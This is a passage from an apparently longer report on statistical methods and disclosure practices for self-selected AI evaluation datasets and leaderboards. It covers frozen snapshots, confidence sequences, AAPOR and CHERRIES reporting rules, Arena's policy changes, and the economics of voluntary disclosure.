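In a continuously updated dataset, a correction that works for the March records may no longer work in June. Maintainers can keep the analysis reproducible by saving a frozen snapshot, a dated copy of the records that nobody edits afterwards. Snapshots also help explain why a figure changed. Suppose the published mean falls from 15 in March to 12 in June, and the maintainers tightened their spam filter in between. If applying the new filter to the March snapshot gives 13, the filter accounts for 2 points of the fall, and changes in the records account for the remaining point.

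To find out whether chatbots are changing, researchers should compare results from the same contributors over time and include at least one unchanged model version. Suppose 40 people test a fixed version in January and June, and its mean gap rises from 12 to 15. The chatbot hasn't changed, so the increase must come from the raters, their questions or chance. If the same people find a gap of 13 for a new version in June, the new version is 2 points better than the old one by their current standards. A chart comparing the old version in January with the new one in June would make the chatbot look 1 point worse.

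Following the same contributors over time removes false trends caused by new contributors, but people who keep testing chatbots for six months may be unusual. Developers also sometimes update a chatbot without changing its name, so the comparison needs a version that the developer has promised not to alter.

Frequent updates create another problem, even with random samples. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true mean if a researcher checks it once. If she checks after each equal batch of data, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 19% after ten batches and about 37% after 100. Someone who watches a live chart and stops when the result looks striking will therefore find false results far more than 5% of the time.

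If a maintainer publishes 12 monthly figures, making each interval about 46% wider keeps the chance that any of them misses the true mean at or below 5%. For a chart that people may check at any time, statisticians use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true mean. In a common version, the intervals are at least 55% wider than ordinary ones. Neither method corrects for selection bias. For the 400 submissions, a confidence sequence would widen the interval from 14.2–15.8 to about 13.7–16.3, which still excludes the true mean of 10.

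## What should be disclosed about a self-selected result?

A mean gap of 15 points looks the same whether maintainers chose the sessions at random or volunteers submitted the ones that annoyed them. Readers can tell the difference only if the maintainers publish how they collected the records. Pollsters and medical researchers have detailed rules for disclosing this, and some AI researchers and leaderboard operators have begun to write their own.

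### Rules for surveys and clinical trials

The *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for survey researchers, lists what members must publish with every result. They must define the population, name whoever paid for the research, and give the exact questions, the dates and the number of completed interviews. They must also state whether they drew people at random from a known list or accepted volunteers, how they recruited them, and whether they paid participants. If they weighted the data, excluded anyone or took steps to stop people answering twice, they must explain how. If they did nothing to check the quality of the data, they must say so.

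AAPOR is especially strict about margins of error. Researchers who survey volunteers may publish one only if they describe in detail the statistical model behind it and how they checked its assumptions. Otherwise they must state that the sample was not random and that they are giving no measure of precision, and explain how this may affect the conclusions. The association has allowed such margins only since 2015 (AAPOR, 2016). Under this rule, the maintainers in the earlier example could not simply publish an interval of 14.2 to 15.8 for their 400 volunteered records, because it assumes a random sample.

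The AAPOR Code covers research on people, and AAPOR does not count AI-generated responses as coming from research participants. The Code's rules therefore fit the human ratings in a self-assessment dataset better than the chatbots' scores, but maintainers could apply the same rules to both.

In *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling*, Baker, Brick and colleagues (2013) argue that researchers who don't sample at random have a greater duty to explain their methods than those who do. They want researchers to state the assumptions behind an estimate and, where possible, show how far the estimate could be off if those assumptions fail. They consider it inappropriate to draw conclusions about a population using a method with no theoretical basis.

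A record of correct predictions can't replace such a basis, as a case in the same report illustrates. The *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, correctly predicted the winner of every presidential election from 1920 to 1932 by counting ballots that people posted back. In 1936 it sent out 10 million ballots, received 2.3 million and predicted the wrong winner. Anyone who knew both numbers could have calculated that 77% of the ballots were missing, but not how the people who hadn't returned them would vote.

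Medical researchers who run web surveys often use a 2004 reporting checklist called CHERRIES. Suppose 10,000 people visit a website, 2,000 of them open the first page of its survey, 500 agree to take part and 400 finish. Under CHERRIES, the researchers would report a view rate of 20% (2,000 out of 10,000), a participation rate of 25% (500 out of 2,000) and a completion rate of 80% (400 out of 500). If they gave only the completion rate, readers might not realise that 4% of visitors finished the survey. The researchers would also report whether anyone could take part, how they advertised the survey, and whether they used cookies or network addresses to detect repeat entries.

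Reports of randomised clinical trials usually follow the CONSORT guidelines, which include a flow diagram. The diagram shows how many people the researchers assessed, how many they excluded and why, how many they assigned to each treatment, how many dropped out, and how many they included in the analysis. Dataset maintainers could draw a similar diagram of the path from session to public record, but unlike trial organisers, they often don't know how many sessions took place.

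A flow diagram accounts for the people in one trial, but not for trials that nobody published. Medical researchers therefore also list trials in public registries before they begin, so that others can notice when results never appear. AAPOR's rules don't give readers this protection. Members must keep a client's findings confidential unless the client authorises their release, so a political campaign could commission five polls and publish only the most flattering one, which could mislead readers even if it met every disclosure rule.

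### The recommendations to Arena

Arena has the same problem with private variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends five changes, which the table compares with the policy Arena published on 30 April 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every score permanently, including private variants' scores | Arena gives private variants' scores only to their developers, but always publishes the score of a public model once testing has begun | In part |
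| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time per developer | Every developer may test several, subject to Arena's capacity | No |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and fully open-source models | Arena may retire a model if it is no longer available, has a newer version, or has several cheaper and better rivals | No |
| Choose pairs mainly to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Arena usually gives every public model the same chance of appearing, but may show new and leading models more often | In part |
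| Publish a full list of removed models | Arena lists every model it has retired from battles | Yes |

Arena's rule for public models prevents a developer from stopping a test that is going badly. But Singh and colleagues were mainly concerned with private variants, which developers can still withdraw at any time. Arena limits private testing overall but sets no numerical limit for any one developer. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must include only public models, so private variants can fill at most 40% of the places in battles.

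Arena has moved away from favouring high scorers in its sampling, but it has not adopted the method that Singh and colleagues recommended. LMArena (2025) stated in its September 2025 policy that a public model's chance of appearing rose with its score and with the uncertainty of that score. Singh and colleagues had criticised the use of scores and wanted something close to the use of uncertainty. The April policy replaced both criteria with a roughly equal chance for each model.

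The public list, which Arena promised from June 2025, nominally meets the fifth recommendation, but it covers only models that Arena has formally retired. Arena doesn't have to list a model that remains eligible but almost never appears, and Singh and colleagues had counted many such models as silently retired.

Arena also made changes outside the five recommendations. It marks a score as preliminary if the votes were collected before the model's release, and removes the mark after enough new votes. Arena may list a model shortly before its public release, but the developer must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. These rules address the problem that arose with Llama 4 Maverick. The April policy, unlike the one from September 2025, also requires developers to keep a newly launched model accessible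 for at least 30 days. Arena will remove a model from the leaderboard if its developer doesn't comply.

In an earlier policy, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, Arena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce the ranking. In its policies of September 2025 and April 2026, it promises only a fraction of the data, although both still state that anyone can audit the leaderboard. With a fraction of the votes, an outsider can check Arena's method of calculation but can't reproduce the published scores exactly.

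### Recording who ran a test

Other AI researchers have built systems for sharing test results from many sources. These make it easier to find out who ran a published test, but they reveal little about tests whose results nobody published.

On Hugging Face, outsiders can propose adding a test score to a model's page. According to Formian Labs' *O-CRA Model Disposition Scores (V2.1)*, which describes a benchmark on the site, such a score is labeled "community-provided" until the model's owner accepts it. Readers can therefore see whether the owner has accepted a score, but not how the contributor chose it. An owner could also accept only the flattering scores, which might make the ones still labeled look less reliable.

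*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared format and a public collection of results for 22,235 models. Contributors state who ran the test (the model's developer, an independent party or the contributor) and whether the result came from a publication or a test run. Once the maintainers accept a record, nobody can edit it, though contributors can attach a correction or retract it. This keeps disagreements visible, such as the scores of 63.7 and 48.8 that different testing software produced for one LLaMA model on the same general knowledge test.

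Each record describes one run, so a developer that ran 20 tests and submitted only the best would produce a valid record, and readers would have no way of knowing about the other 19. The format also only partly supports results from human preference votes, so maintainers of a self-assessment dataset would need to extend it.

The website Evaluation Cards combines these records with descriptions of the tests and warns readers when information is missing. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) used the site to examine about 102,000 results and found that 98.2% of model-test pairs had results from only one party. Selective publication is hard to detect when there is rarely a second result to compare. Among 181 cases where several organisations had reported results on the same measure, 52% had results that differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold.

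The site can also link to a preregistration, a plan that researchers publish before they run a test. If the plan mentioned five tests and the researchers reported two, readers could ask about the other three. But none of the 635 tests in the collection had such a link. The EvalEval Coalition's *How to use Evaluation Cards* describes a verified mark for results that an organisation submits through its own Hugging Face account. The mark helps confirm where a result came from, but a developer can earn it for its best result without disclosing the others.

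| System | Who ran the test? | Tests run but not published? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face label | Shows only whether the model's owner has accepted the score | No |
| Every Eval Ever | Yes, as stated by the contributor | No |
| Evaluation Cards | Yes, from Every Eval Ever | Only through a link to a preregistration, which no test had |

### Does competition encourage disclosure?

Evidence from Hugging Face suggests that developers who do well on a leaderboard don't document their models carefully, though they have the skills and the attention. In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues found that only 2.2% of 456,545 usable models had a description of their risks and limitations, while 15.9% had some account of how well they performed.

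The researchers then analysed a smaller group of models with open training data and enough technical information. This group has 7,092 models in the analysis but 7,902 in the abstract, which probably has two digits swapped. In this group, the odds that a model had a risk description were about 2.5 times as high if its developer had also reported an evaluation.

But among the 789 models that had entered Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, more accurate models were less likely to have a risk description. An increase of one standard deviation in accuracy was associated with 53.4% lower odds of having one, after adjusting for characteristics such as model size and team size. For a model with the group's average chance of 8.7%, that would mean a fall to about 4%.

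The study doesn't show that competition caused the difference, because developers who care most about rankings may be less interested in documentation. The researchers checked only whether a description existed, not whether it was good. A description of risks is also different from an account of how many tests the developer ran. Still, the result gives little reason to expect the most successful participants to volunteer information about their weaknesses.

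### Nine things to disclose

Selection can distort a self-assessment dataset in different ways, and each takes different information to detect. The table lists what maintainers should publish and which problem each item can reveal.

| Disclosure | What to publish | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | The sessions, models or people that the figure should describe | Readers may apply a figure for test sessions to all conversations |
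| Invitations | Who heard about the dataset, how, and whether they saw the scores before deciding to submit | Some groups may be missing, or people may choose sessions by their gap |
| Attempts and submissions | The number of sessions that people started, finished and submitted | Contributors may submit only their most striking or flattering sessions |
| Exclusions | How many records the maintainers removed, why, and the mean with and without them | Maintainers may remove large gaps or retired chatbots |
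| Repeat contributors | The number of contributors and the share of records from the most active | A few unusual people may determine the result |
| Contributors' interests | The share of records from developers, their competitors and people they pay | Participants may be gaming the result |
| Rater pool | Who rated the sessions, how they got the task, and whether they saw the chatbot's name and self-score | Raters may be unusually strict, or the self-score may influence them |
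| Test version | The exact prompts and the version of each chatbot | A new prompt or a special variant may explain the result |
| Snapshot date | The date of the figures, a frozen copy of the data and a list of changes | A change in the records may look like a change in the chatbots |

The snapshot date would have made it easier to interpret ACAT, whose website and published file gave conflicting figures.

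The number of attempts is probably the most useful of these disclosures and the hardest to obtain. If a developer ran 20 sessions and submitted only the one with the smallest gap, readers who were told this would know not to trust the result.

Maintainers can't rely on the developer to report the other 19, but they can require all sessions to take place on their website and number each one as it starts. The developer could still practise elsewhere to find an easy topic, but because the gap varies from session to session, a good practice session wouldn't guarantee a good numbered one. If contributors run the test in other chat windows, the maintainers should say that they don't know the number of attempts.

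### A sample statement

The maintainers might publish the following statement about the 400 submissions in the earlier example. The details about contributors, dates and invitations are invented and were not part of that example.

> In 400 records that volunteers submitted, chatbots rated themselves an average of 15 points higher than people rated them. The gap was 20 points in 300 records and zero in the other 100. The target population is the 10,000 complete sessions that people ran on the project's website between 1 March and 31 May 2026. After showing both scores, the website invited every user to submit the session. Users submitted 4% of the sessions, and the website did not store the scores from the rest. If the gaps in the unsubmitted sessions also lie between 0 and 20 points, the mean gap for all 10,000 sessions is between 0.6 and 19.8 points. The maintainers give no margin of error,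 because contributors chose what to submit. The maintainers removed no records. The records come from 160 people, and the ten most active supplied 120 records. Six contributors, who together supplied 20 records, said they worked for an AI developer. All contributors rated their own sessions and knew the chatbot's name and self-score. All sessions used version 2 of the test. The figures describe the dataset as it stood on 1 June 2026, and anyone can download a frozen copy.

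If the records are genuine, the statement supports the claim that chatbots rated themselves 20 points higher than their users did in at least 300 of the 10,000 sessions. This holds however contributors chose which sessions to submit, because the unsubmitted sessions could only add to the count.

A reader of the statement would see that chatbots on this website might overrate themselves by an average of anywhere from almost zero to almost 20 points. The statement therefore doesn't support the claim that the average is 15. In the example, the true average is 10, though the reader couldn't know that.

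Few people will read three paragraphs beside every number on a live chart. Maintainers could display "+15 in 400 volunteered records, 4% of sessions" and put the full statement one click away. AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) explains that readers should not have to search several documents or links for this information. A short label would also be more likely to stay with the number when someone copies the chart into a news article.

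### Objections to disclosure

Detailed disclosure can reveal who contributed. If a dataset lists the date, language, topic and contributor's employer for each session, a colleague might recognise the one person who asked about tenancy law in Welsh. AAPOR requires researchers to consider whether someone could use AI tools to identify participants by combining published details. Maintainers can reduce the risk by publishing totals, such as the count of 20 records from AI developers' employees, and leaving employers out of individual records.

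Repeat contributions are harder to report safely. HumanAIOS's technical documentation describes replacing researchers' identities with codes that can't easily be reversed. Readers can then count each person's sessions without learning their name. But the code also links those sessions, which together may reveal more about the person than any single session. Publishing only the share of records from the most active contributors avoids this, though outsiders then have to trust the maintainers' count.

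Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some tests secret. Publishing scores for every private variant could reveal an unreleased product or a failed training method. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has valid uses, including letting Arena's visitors try models in development, but they still want Arena to publish all the scores.

A compromise would be to publish only the number of variants tested, without their names or scores, when the developer releases a model. Readers could then estimate how much luck had contributed to the result. They still couldn't work out how good the developer's typical model is, because the number wouldn't show how much the variants really differed. But they could tell a developer that tested 27 variants from one that tested a single model, and the disclosure would reveal very little about the product.

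Small groups may not have time to make these disclosures. Individuals contributed about 88% of the usable models that Chakraborti and colleagues examined, and larger teams were more likely to describe risks. Chakraborti and colleagues warn that such documentation can overwhelm people who work alone. Batzner and colleagues respond to a similar problem by accepting incomplete records and providing software that converts existing test logs.

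Most of the nine disclosures need little work if the maintainers plan for them. A website can automatically count sessions, submissions, exclusions and repeat contributors, and store the test version. Contributors would need to answer perhaps two questions, about their employer and how they heard about the project. Busy people might abandon a long form, and the dataset would lose their sessions.

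Publishing the exact rules of a filter helps people evade it. If contributors know that the maintainers investigate anyone who submits ten identical ratings in a row, a cheat can avoid investigation by changing the tenth. Maintainers could instead publish each filter's general purpose, the number of records it removed and its effect on the mean. For example, they might report that a filter for repeated ratings removed 30 records and raised the mean gap from 14 to 15.

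Keeping a filter's rules secret also lets maintainers use it to remove results they dislike. An independent reviewer could check the full rules and the removed records without making them public. Maintainers could also publish the rules after replacing them, so outsiders could examine past decisions without learning how to evade the current filter.

### When silence is bad news

Economic theory suggests that maintainers might not need to require disclosure. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why sellers may voluntarily reveal unfavourable information. If buyers know that a seller could easily prove its product was good, they will take its silence as a sign that the product is bad.

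Suppose an independent laboratory has measured the mean gaps of five developers' chatbots as 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Each developer can publish its own result or keep it secret, and each wants readers to believe that its gap is small. If all five stay silent, readers will assume the average, 15, so the developers with gaps of 5 and 10 do better by publishing. Readers then know that the silent chatbots have an average gap of 20, so the developer with a gap of 15 publishes too. The remaining two average 22.5, so the developer with a gap of 20 also publishes. Only the developer with the largest gap stays silent, and readers can work out what that gap is.

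The same reasoning could apply to how many sessions a developer ran before submitting one. A developer that ran only one session would say so, and readers would grow suspicious of developers that didn't. But the argument requires several conditions that open datasets often don't meet.

Readers can draw a firm conclusion from silence only if they know that the silent party has a result. Suppose there were only a 50% chance that each of the five developers had had its chatbot measured. If the developers with measured gaps of 20 and 25 stayed silent, readers would assume a gap of about 17 for any silent developer, because many silent developers would have no result to hide. The two would therefore have no reason to publish gaps larger than that. In an open dataset, readers rarely know whether a developer tested other variants or whether a volunteer counted her attempts.

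The benefit of publishing must also outweigh the burden. Suppose that publishing a result harms a developer as much as a gap 3 points larger would, perhaps because it requires legal checks or reveals a trade secret. When only the chatbots with gaps of 20 and 25 remain, the developer of the better one can improve readers' estimate from 22.5 to 20 by publishing. That gain of 2.5 points is smaller than the harm, so both developers stay silent. For a volunteer who gains nothing from the published figure, even a short form may be too much trouble, so readers can infer almost nothing about her session from her silence.

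The information must also be verifiable. If nobody can check a developer's claim to have run only one session, a developer that ran 50 can make the same claim, and honest developers can't prove they are different. Numbering each session when it starts would make such claims much easier to check.

Finally, readers have to notice what is missing and draw the right conclusion. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they examined lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Readers may come to see such omissions as normal when they are this common, and many people look only at the rank or the score. Evaluation Cards makes omissions harder to miss by stating them in plain language, for instance that nobody has documented how a tester prompted a model. The site doesn't lower a model's score for them, so they hurt a developer only if readers care about them.

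Readers can sometimes reasonably infer that undisclosed information is unfavorable. If a website automatically counts each developer's sessions, and one developer hides its count when most others publish theirs, that developer probably ran many sessions. Readers should not draw the same conclusion about a volunteer who left an optional question blank.

A public commitment to disclose can also make a missing detail more informative. Organisations that join the voluntary scheme described in AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative Disclosure Elements* (2021) agree to publish a set list of details as soon as they release a survey. A member that omits one of these details has broken that commitment, whereas a non-member may have overlooked it.

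Maintainers can remove much of the ambiguity by requiring an answer but accepting "unknown" or "not done". AAPOR's *Call for Comments* on its 2026 revision gives a similar reason for asking researchers to state what they did not do as well as what they did. It would make sense to require more disclosure from developers who submit results about their own chatbots than from volunteers. Developers have more to gain from a flattering result and usually have the staff to keep records. A strict rule for everyone could also drive away the volunteers whose unselected sessions dilute the ones developers choose to submit.
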